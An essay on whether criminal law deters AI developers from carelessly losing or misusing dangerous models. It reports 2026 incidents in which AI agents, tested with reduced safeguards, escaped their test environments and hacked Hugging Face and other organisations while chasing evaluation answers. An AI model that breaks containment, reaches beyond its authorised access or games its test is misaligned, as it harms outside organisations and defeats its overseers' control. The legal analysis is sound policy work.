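# Criminal penalties for developers who misuse or leak dangerous AI models: do they deter?

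## Criminal penalties, civil penalties and how each is meant to deter

AI developers are the companies that train AI models, together with their executives and staff. Their most capable systems can break into computer networks, and a stolen or badly controlled model could do serious damage. Governments can punish a developer that lets this happen in two main ways. A civil penalty is a sum that the developer owes the state for breaking a rule. A criminal sanction follows conviction of an offence and can mean prison, a criminal fine or court-ordered probation of a company. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that damages and reporting rules are not enough and that AI companies should also face criminal prosecution.

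Deterrence is the reduction in violations caused by fear of a penalty. It excludes crimes prevented by keeping offenders locked up, and compliance by people who think the law is right. Nobody has yet measured deterrence among AI developers, so the available evidence comes from other regulated fields, such as pollution control and price-fixing. How well that evidence applies to AI developers depends partly on what the developer did wrong.

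### Four kinds of conduct

Talk of "misusing or leaking" a dangerous model runs together at least four things.

Criminal law already applies to someone at a developer who deliberately uses a model to cause or threaten serious harm. An engineer with access to a version that lacks safeguards could use it to attack a bank's network and demand a ransom. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners, the use of AI essentially doesn't change how a user's guilt is analyzed. Prosecutors have to show a criminal act and the required intent, as they would if the engineer had used any other tool.

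Theft and deliberate disclosure of model weights are a different matter. The weights are the numbers a trained model consists of, and whoever has a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. The culprit might be a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a grudge. Either way the developer is usually the victim, so a long sentence for the thief gives the developer no direct reason to buy better locks. (A developer that chooses to publish its weights, which is called an open release, has leaked nothing, although strangers end up with the same file.)

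A developer can also accidentally leak its model's weights or give outsiders access to a restricted model, for example by misconfiguring a server. Such carelessness gains the developer only the time and money it saved on security.

An AI agent can also do harm that nobody instructed it to do. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, code and accounts. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe notes that a human who did the same would have committed a series of offences. But an AI system cannot commit an offence, because it is not a legal person.

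These differences matter because a threat can only influence someone who is making a decision. The extortionist and the thief each choose to commit a crime. When a developer loses weights through carelessness, or its agent does harm unprompted, the important decisions came earlier and probably seemed dull, such as how much to spend on access controls, whether to seal off a test environment properly, or whether to delay a launch by a month. A statute that jails people for stealing weights may be a good one without changing any of those decisions.

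### What a prosecutor has to prove

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. To collect a civil penalty, the state usually needs to show only that a violation is more likely than not. If the state relies on prosecution alone, some violators will therefore go unpunished even though the evidence against them would have supported a civil penalty.

Most crimes require both a forbidden act or omission and a guilty state of mind, known as mens rea. The levels of mens rea, from highest to lowest, are roughly intent, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. Most ordinary American criminal statutes require knowledge, which Just Security explains as knowing the facts that made the conduct criminal, whether or not the defendant knew it was against the law. In some regulatory fields, including export controls, prosecutors must also prove wilfulness, meaning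 that the defendant knew he was doing something unlawful. If a defendant deliberately avoids finding out the facts, courts can treat this wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge.

Recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk, is the level that matters most for a developer that meant no harm. Three cases that Just Security reviews suggest how hard it is to prove against the maker of a product. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew of the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service. By contrast, a jury convicted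 Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after the two large dogs she kept in a San Francisco apartment building killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train them, and kept walking them past her neighbours through about 30 incidents of threatening or uncontrolled behaviour. The California Supreme Court later held that the necessary state of mind was awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers another person's life.

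Just Security infers from three cases that a developer's general awareness that its model might be dangerous would probably not support a conviction. Repeated, credible warnings of a specific, imminent harm might support one if the developer also refused feasible and widely recognised safeguards. That inference seems fair, but three cases are limited evidence, and none involved an AI model like today's. If guilt depends on having received warnings, a developer also has some reason not to commission the tests that would produce them. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly addresses this problem, because a prosecutor must still show that the ignorance was deliberate.

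Convicting a developer for helping a customer commit a crime is harder still, because prosecutors must show that the developer acted with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. The managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, met that description because staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to hide what was being sold and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and the Department of Justice dropped its case four days into the trial. A developer selling a general-purpose model looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

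Strict liability is at the bottom of the scale and requires no proof of fault. It is common in civil regulation, where a company that misses a reporting deadline can owe a penalty whatever its reasons. In American criminal law, Slabe notes, the Supreme Court has largely confined strict liability to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. A legislature that wants severe punishment will therefore normally have to require prosecutors to prove the defendant's state of mind as well.

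### What a conviction adds

Unlike civil penalties, criminal penalties can include prison, but only for individuals. A convicted company can be fined or put on probation. Civil penalties can apply to both companies and individuals.

A criminal fine may also hurt more than a civil payment of the same size. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives two reasons. Companies can and usually do insure themselves against civil liability, but insurers generally cannot cover criminal fines. Companies also cannot deduct criminal fines from taxable income as a business expense. The tax difference matters mainly in comparison with damages, since American law also bars deductions for many civil penalties paid to a government. Insurance matters more for AI, because a developer whose insurer pays for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them, unless the insurer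 watches closely and prices the policy accordingly.

Criminal penalties also carry stigma. Shavell treats the label "criminal" as a sanction in its own right because it brings shame and can reduce a person's earning power. Some writers worry that the label loses its force as legislatures attach it to increasingly trivial acts. Shavell replies that this happens only if the public knows just that someone is a criminal, because people who know what the offence was can judge how serious it is.

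Slabe notes that a court that convicts a company can also order it to withdraw a model, withhold a capability, or build a compliance programme under supervision during probation. Civil courts can impose some of these measures through injunctions, without a conviction. Slabe's stronger argument is that a conviction condemns the company, while damages move money between two parties without declaring that anyone did wrong.

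### How a company can be guilty of a crime

A company has no mind, so courts need a rule for deciding whose guilty mind counts as the company's. American federal courts use *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". In the leading case, *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the government prosecuted a railroad and its assistant traffic manager for paying illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The railroad argued that it could not be guilty of an employee's crime. The Supreme Court disagreed because, in Just Security's summary, corporations act only through their agents. A company therefore answers for an offence by even a quite junior employee if the employee acted within the scope of the job and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. Good safeguards are no defence, because the rule concerns only whether the employee's crime counts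 as the company's own.

English law was much narrower for a long time. Prosecutors had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", which they could rarely do in a large organisation. The law firm SHMA attributes this to decentralised decisions and dispersed responsibility, and courts sometimes held that even a chief executive lacked the necessary authority. Parliament has since replaced this test. Companies became liable for economic crimes committed by their senior managers from 26 December 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extends the rule to every offence, including computer misuse and data protection offences, according to the law firm Willkie.

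Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually running them. Job titles are not decisive. The manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. This means the act must be of a type the job involves, but nobody needs to have approved the crime. The company has no compliance defence, and it can be guilty even where it was the victim, as when a manager diverts its funds to their own account. It is unclear how much prosecutors will use the rule. As of July 2026, they had brought no cases under the version that took effect in 2023.

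Fewer employees can make a company guilty under English law than under American law, but under English law the crime need not benefit the company. Suppose a junior engineer at an AI company sells model weights to a foreign buyer and keeps the money. The company is probably innocent in both countries, in the United States because the sale did not benefit it and in England because the engineer was not a senior manager. If the head of security made the same sale, an English prosecutor might at least argue that the company was guilty too.

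Both rules depend on a human having committed a crime. When a developer loses weights through carelessness, there may be no such person unless the legislature has made the carelessness itself an offence. In Slabe's view, neither rule can apply to an AI agent, because it is not an employee and has no guilty mind. But Just Security predicts that as companies hand decisions over to AI systems, they will more often become criminally liable through them, and that courts may come to consider whether a system acted within the scope of its "employment".

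### The economic model of deterrence

The standard account of how sanctions deter goes back to the economist Gary Becker. In Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, offenders do not differ from other people in their basic motives. They differ in their costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. In symbols, the expected value of the offence is

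EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, Y the offender's income including the proceeds of the offence, and U the satisfaction he gets from that income. For an offender who is indifferent to risk this reduces to a simple comparison. The threat deters him if p × f is greater than his gain.

Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a security measure, and the state would detect and punish one such violation in ten. To deter the developer, the fine must exceed $100 million, because a 10% chance of paying $100 million costs $10 million on average. But if the developer can pay only $60 million before it goes bankrupt, its expected loss is at most $6 million, and skipping the measure still gains it $4 million on average. Even a $1 billion fine would not deter it, because it could not pay more than $60 million.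 Lawyers call such an offender judgment-proof. The state could still deter this firm with fines alone, but only by raising the chance of punishment above one in six.

Becker's model separates the certainty of punishment from its severity. Raising certainty requires paying for more investigators, prosecutors and judges, while raising a fine costs society almost nothing because the treasury receives what the offender pays. This gives governments a reason to catch few violators and punish them very heavily, which Becker suspected explained the harsh punishments of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also recognized that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Fines are further limited by what the offender can pay.

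People who dislike risk fear a small chance of a large fine more than a large chance of a small one, even when the average loss is the same. With prison, the effect may be reversed. Shavell supposes that a first year in prison, with its shock and disgrace, causes 100 units of suffering and a second year only 50. A certain one-year sentence then causes 100 units of expected suffering, while a 50% chance of two years causes 75, although the expected time in prison is the same. If executives feel this way about prison, as seems likely for people with a reputation to lose, short sentences that courts actually impose should deter them better than long ones that courts hardly ever impose.

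### When prison is worth its cost

Unlike a fine, a prison sentence harms the offender without enriching anyone, and the public pays for it. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, therefore argues that monetary sanctions should come first, and that prison becomes worth its cost when the monetary sanction needed to deter would exceed what the offender owns. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, adds that a well-designed system rarely imposes nonmonetary sanctions. If courts had perfect information, they would never need to impose them, because everyone whom the threat could deter would already have obeyed.

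In later chapters, he names four factors that strengthen the case for prison: few assets, a good chance of escaping punishment, a large private gain, and a large expected harm. Murder is an example of how they combine. When he wrote, the median household with a head under 35 had a net worth of about $9,000, and about 42% of reported murders led to imprisonment. If the only sanction were monetary, the expected penalty for a murder by someone with that net worth would have been at most $3,780.

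An employee who sells model weights resembles Shavell's typical criminal rather closely. His savings are modest compared with the harm, a buyer may pay him a great deal, and he has every reason to hide what he did, so fines alone will not deter him. It is harder to say whether they would deter a careless developer. Shavell thought that companies ordinarily have enough assets for civil sanctions to deter them tolerably well, even where an officer deliberately leaves out a warning and people die. He also thought that carelessness needs smaller penalties than crime does, because it usually saves only the cost of a precaution. Both points apply to a rich developer that skimps on a server audit, but less well to a start-up with a powerful model and little money, or to any developer for which a precaution means months of delay while competitors move ahead. Some harms would also exceed the assets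 of any company.

A firm that breaks a safety rule and covers it up is less likely to be punished, so the sanction must be larger to have the same deterrent effect. Shavell uses this to explain why the law often treats a cover-up as criminal even when the original breach was not. The same reasoning applies to a developer that hides a leak.

Besides using prison, the state can deter a judgment-proof offender by punishing the dangerous act instead of waiting for harm. Shavell gives the example of an act with a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of damage. If the penalty applies only after the damage occurs, it fully deters only someone who can pay $1,000. A penalty for the act itself can be $100, the expected harm, because it is owed whether or not anything goes wrong. In AI law, the first penalty corresponds to a harm-based offence, which is complete only when harm occurs, and the second to a conduct-based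 offence, such as skipping a required test. The drawback of punishing conduct is that the authorities must estimate how dangerous the act was without an accident as evidence.

### Where the model may fail

As Shavell accepts, people respond to the punishment they expect, which may be very different from the punishment they face. He reads the evidence as showing that, on the whole, higher expected sanctions reduce violations. For example, crime has risen during police strikes, and tax evasion has fallen as audits and penalties increased. But he acknowledges that some studies found small effects, and suggests this may be partly because offenders misjudge sanctions and discount distant prison terms. AI developers have very few prosecutions on which to base their expectations, so they could as easily overestimate the risk of punishment as ignore it.

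A company also probably doesn't weigh gains against losses as one person would. For example, a manager sets the launch date, an engineer skips a check, and years later shareholders bear most of the fine. By then the manager may have collected a bonus. This is a reason to threaten individuals with prison, which they cannot pass on to shareholders. But the same division of labour makes individuals hard to convict, because each may have known too little to have been reckless.

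The last objection is that punishment can discourage things the public wants. In theory, a fault-based offence avoids this because a developer that takes proper care has no reason to fear even a heavy sanction, but this is true only if courts judge correctly. Shavell imagines a lost hiker who will not enter an empty cabin to telephone for help because he fears being convicted of breaking in. A cautious developer might similarly abandon useful research, including safety research, where the standard of proper care is unsettled, as it is for AI agents.

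Criminal penalties may also discourage candour, because an engineer who writes an honest account of a failure may be writing evidence for the prosecution. Slabe notes that public knowledge of the July intrusion rested largely on voluntary disclosure. Less candour could weaken deterrence by lowering the chance of punishment. Suppose a solvent developer faces a $60 million fine with a 10% chance of punishment, an expected cost of $6 million. If the legislature raises the fine to $90 million, but frightened staff stop recording their mistakes and the chance of punishment falls to 6%, the expected cost drops to $5.4 million. The harsher law then deters less than the old one.

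## Intrusions by AI agents in 2026 and the limits of computer-crime law

In 2026 four American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies said nobody had intended the break-ins. Unauthorised access to a computer is a federal crime that can carry up to twenty years in prison, yet as of late November no prosecutor had announced charges against any of the four. Much of the reason is the wording of the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

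### How the intrusions came to light

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and says it had reduced their safeguards for the tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that the models escaped onto the internet on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's production systems two days later. The models were apparently looking for answers to their test. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

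The measured harm was small for an attack of that size. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found access to only five customer datasets, which were apparently linked to hacking tests.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had done it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and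 leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. In November, California sued the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also entered foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that swarms of them gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint also lists Australian government websites among the targets. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly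 reported only 27 incidents. Not every loss of control was necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations.

Anthropic found its intrusions by reviewing the transcripts of its own hacking evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it announced that its models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations. It blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no connection. Meta gave much the same explanation for an intrusion into another company, and Google later made a similar disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*. An opinion piece in Common Dreams says Google's model hacked three companies.

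Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure had not noticed the intrusions until the disclosure. If victims often miss these intrusions, the chance that a developer is punished depends heavily on whether it reports itself.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The simplest offence in the Act is intentionally accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A prosecutor who charged OpenAI with this offence would have little trouble proving most of the elements. A protected computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers most company systems, including Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had not authorised the agents to enter, and they used stolen credentials. They obtained information by accessing the five datasets.

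Access is a little harder to prove, because the prosecutor has to establish who accessed the computers. Software cannot commit a crime, so the agents' access would have to count as OpenAI's own. There is some precedent for this in *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. A person can therefore access a computer through a program he no longer controls.

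The case against the developer fails for lack of intent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that nothing indicates the companies directed their agents to enter another network. He also thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that runs it. Anthropic's instructions suggest that its staff believed the test environment was offline, which counts in the company's favour.

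Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct. But that doctrine, *respondeat superior*, does not establish criminal liability here, because no employee is known to have had a guilty mind.

A second offence, in section 1030(a)(5)(B), looks more promising. It applies to a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues call this a built-in recklessness standard. They suggest a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to set a highly capable model to exploit software vulnerabilities when its safeguards had been deliberately disabled and it had some connection to the outside world.

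Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. Someone who deliberately breaks into a hospital's network to look around and recklessly crashes it commits this offence. A developer that meant to stay out of other people's networks does not commit it, however badly it ran its test. Damage could be another obstacle in the Hugging Face case. The Act defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, and Hugging Face reported no impact on its other customer-facing models and datasets.

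Cohen and colleagues rely on *Morris* and on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which a car maker's remote software update caused unintended damage. The court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable without wanting the damage. But the access was deliberate in both, because Morris wrote his program to spread and Porsche chose to send its update. The cases are therefore weak support for prosecuting a developer whose agent escaped. The alert acknowledges that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

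The Act's other main offences have stricter requirements. One requires proof of intent to defraud, and another requires proof that the defendant knowingly transmitted code and intended it to cause damage.

### Deliberate misuse and the official position

Small differences in what an engineer intends or believes can change whether he is guilty. An engineer who orders an agent to break into Hugging Face and copy the datasets is guilty, because he intends the access and the agent is only his tool. The case is less clear if he tells the agent to get the best score by any means, knows that it is connected to the internet, and has watched earlier versions break into other websites for answers. A prosecutor could argue that he was practically certain the agent would break in and so intended it. If he gives the same instruction but believes that the test environment is sealed, he has not intentionally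 accessed anything, even if that belief is careless. On the public evidence, the July intrusion was closest to this last case, although the missed warnings weaken OpenAI's position.

Federal officials have concentrated on people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Act against them. The order predates the July intrusions and does not change what prosecutors must prove. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless warn that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face a risk of criminal liability that did not exist a few months earlier. That seems overstated for a company that never meant its agents to leave the test.

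FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but that it could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then altered and spread. Neither category includes a developer that tests a dangerous model carelessly. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke more broadly, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law, though it had no plans to regulate AI.

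Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section at the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thinks prosecutors have statutes they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. They would then have discretion over whether to make an example of one. If he has the reckless-damage offence in mind, prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access. Even so, an official's statement about priorities does not bind the next official, so a cautious company would not treat Patel's answer as a promise.

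### Was the attack foreseeable?

Some legal scholars doubt that a prosecution could succeed even if recklessness were enough. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway. That is stricter than the usual meaning of recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, even when the developer is far from certain that a crime will follow.

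Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah considers whether the agent itself could have the guilty mind. He notes that courts have not had to deal with a guilty mind in anything but a human, and he doubts they are ready to.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. In one scenario, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it. The user did not intend the crime, the developer could not predict what the agent would do, and the agent is not a legal person, so nobody is responsible. Krook's proposed remedies include strict liability offences for developers.

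This reasoning depends on the claim that the developer could not have predicted the crime, which the California Attorney General denies. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It adds that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, hesitantly compares such a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could.

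Foreseeability alone proves only negligence. To prove recklessness, prosecutors need evidence that particular people saw the risk and accepted it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and a criminal case could depend on which of the two happened. Staff who understood the signs and carried on were consciously taking a risk, while those who never noticed them were at most negligent. Internal messages and alert logs would probably show which it was, and investigators have been trying to obtain records of this kind.

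Industry practice may also help the defence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If most of the industry uses the same weak controls, a prosecutor will find it harder to argue that one company rejected a widely recognised safeguard. OpenAI's spokesman similarly said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

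Later cases would be easier to prosecute. Calo expects later defendants to struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable, because one has now happened. For example, according to California's complaint, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot, after the company had tightened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. By then the company could hardly claim that it had never imagined an escape. It would still have a defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because an intrusion can be foreseeable without being intended.

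### Lawsuits and investigations

Civil claims avoid many of these problems, and they came first. Hugging Face had the most obvious claim, because the Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not take legal action for now, although he wanted some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes. He had said earlier that he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

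Instead, a public-interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, as Lotz (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

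The suit relies on California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision, which covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or "causes to be accessed" one. That wording fits a developer whose agents did the accessing better than the federal statute does. The plaintiff also invokes section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that the harm was not foreseeable.

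The suit's weak point is still proving what OpenAI knew. The plaintiff says OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But OpenAI could have known that agents had escaped without knowing that they were entering someone's computer. A state prosecutor could in principle charge the same offence, but would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI knew about the entry, and the ban on blaming the AI applies only in civil cases.

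By 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Mack's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026). A letter from a coalition of attorneys general warned that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes (City & State PA, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

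California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI meant its agents to break in. The state wants an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 admitted incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might instead count violations by, for example, the number of customers the company misled, and reach a far larger figure. An injunction that restricted how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the penalties under either count.

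Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports that it concerns the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents" and possible continuing violations of state law. Mayes did not name the other companies or the banks. The investigation may not lead to charges, and it would face the same questions about state of mind.

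### What moved the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted before anyone penalised them. Anthropic searched its own records and, in July, published what it found. In August OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, restricted internet access, closer monitoring and tighter control over its model weights. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The first lawsuit came almost two weeks later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

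Although the order of events rules out an actual penalty as the cause, fear of one may still have played a part, because deterrence works through the sanctions that people expect. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by the time OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records before the company announced its new safeguards in August.

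Other motives could explain the same behaviour. OpenAI had reason to contain its agents to protect itself, since they had allegedly compromised its systems. Its reputation was also suffering. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and pledged to invest significantly more in safeguards. Commercial pressure is another plausible motive. Major American banks have been blocking outside AI agents from operating inside customer accounts, although it is not clear that the July intrusion was the reason.

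Anthropic's decision to disclose is the most informative, because it could probably have kept quiet. Two of its three victims had not noticed the intrusions, and a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits might have fixed the fault and told nobody. But OpenAI's admission made it likely that regulators and journalists would ask every large developer about similar intrusions, so disclosing early may have looked safer than being found out.

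Developers show clearer signs of taking liability in general seriously. Anthropic has warned that responsibility for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed. If he described their request correctly, they expect liability to cost them something, though this is evidence about lawsuits and damages more than about prison.

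Lawyers are also telling developers how to protect themselves. Cohen and colleagues advise them to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it, because this can help defeat an accusation of recklessness. Keeping such records could improve safety if it makes senior staff consider the risks before approving a decision, but it could also produce little more than paperwork. The threat of liability may also make developers less open with investigators. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents and had engaged constructively with the state.

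Weak motivation does not fully explain why OpenAI's agent escaped in September. Investigators and the press were already watching the company, and it had promised to do better. It detected the escape within minutes, whereas in July, according to the complaint, it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. But it had not arranged for the run to stop automatically. A heavier penalty might have persuaded the company to build that control sooner or to delay the run until the control was ready, but it could not have made up for a fault that nobody at the company knew about.

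Les Leopold argues in Common Dreams that one serious prosecution could change the industry's behaviour "almost overnight". His evidence is a suspicion that executives would quickly impose effective controls if the alternative were jail. He may be right about executives who believed jail was likely, but under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, jail is very unlikely for those who never intended their agents to enter anyone's computer. A prosecution that failed over intent would show every other developer this, and could leave them less worried than before.

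## Stolen, leaked and published models

Intent is much easier to prove against an employee who secretly copies his employer's files. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. But the judge threw out the espionage counts in August, and in September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the theft.

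### The theft from Google

Ding, who wrote software for the data centres where Google trains and runs large models, copied files about the chips, the networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He did not take model weights, which would have let someone run a model the same day. The files would at most have helped a company build the systems for training a model, and an expert witness for the defence doubted even that.

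According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022. A few weeks later, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and circulated a document saying that the company just needed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

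Google missed these uploads for more than a year. According to The Wire China's report on the trial, Ding pasted text into a notes app and exported the notes as PDF files, which removed the details that Google's monitoring software relied on. That software was logging about six million uploads and downloads a day. In December 2023 Google noticed 66 new uploads, and an investigator questioned Ding by video. Ding was in China during the call and had left his badge with an intern, who swiped it so that he seemed to be at the office. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted Google's files, and the investigator closed the case.

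Three weeks later someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor event in Beijing. Google searched his earlier activity only after this tip, and found the rest. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

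Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. Economic espionage, under section 1831, carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. For this offence, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organisation acting for one.

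Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that knowledge or intent. The dates seem to have mattered, because the charges covered thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but the clearest signs of an interest in helping the Chinese state come from late 2023. That was when Ding was courting a state-owned company and applied to a Shanghai talent programme, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

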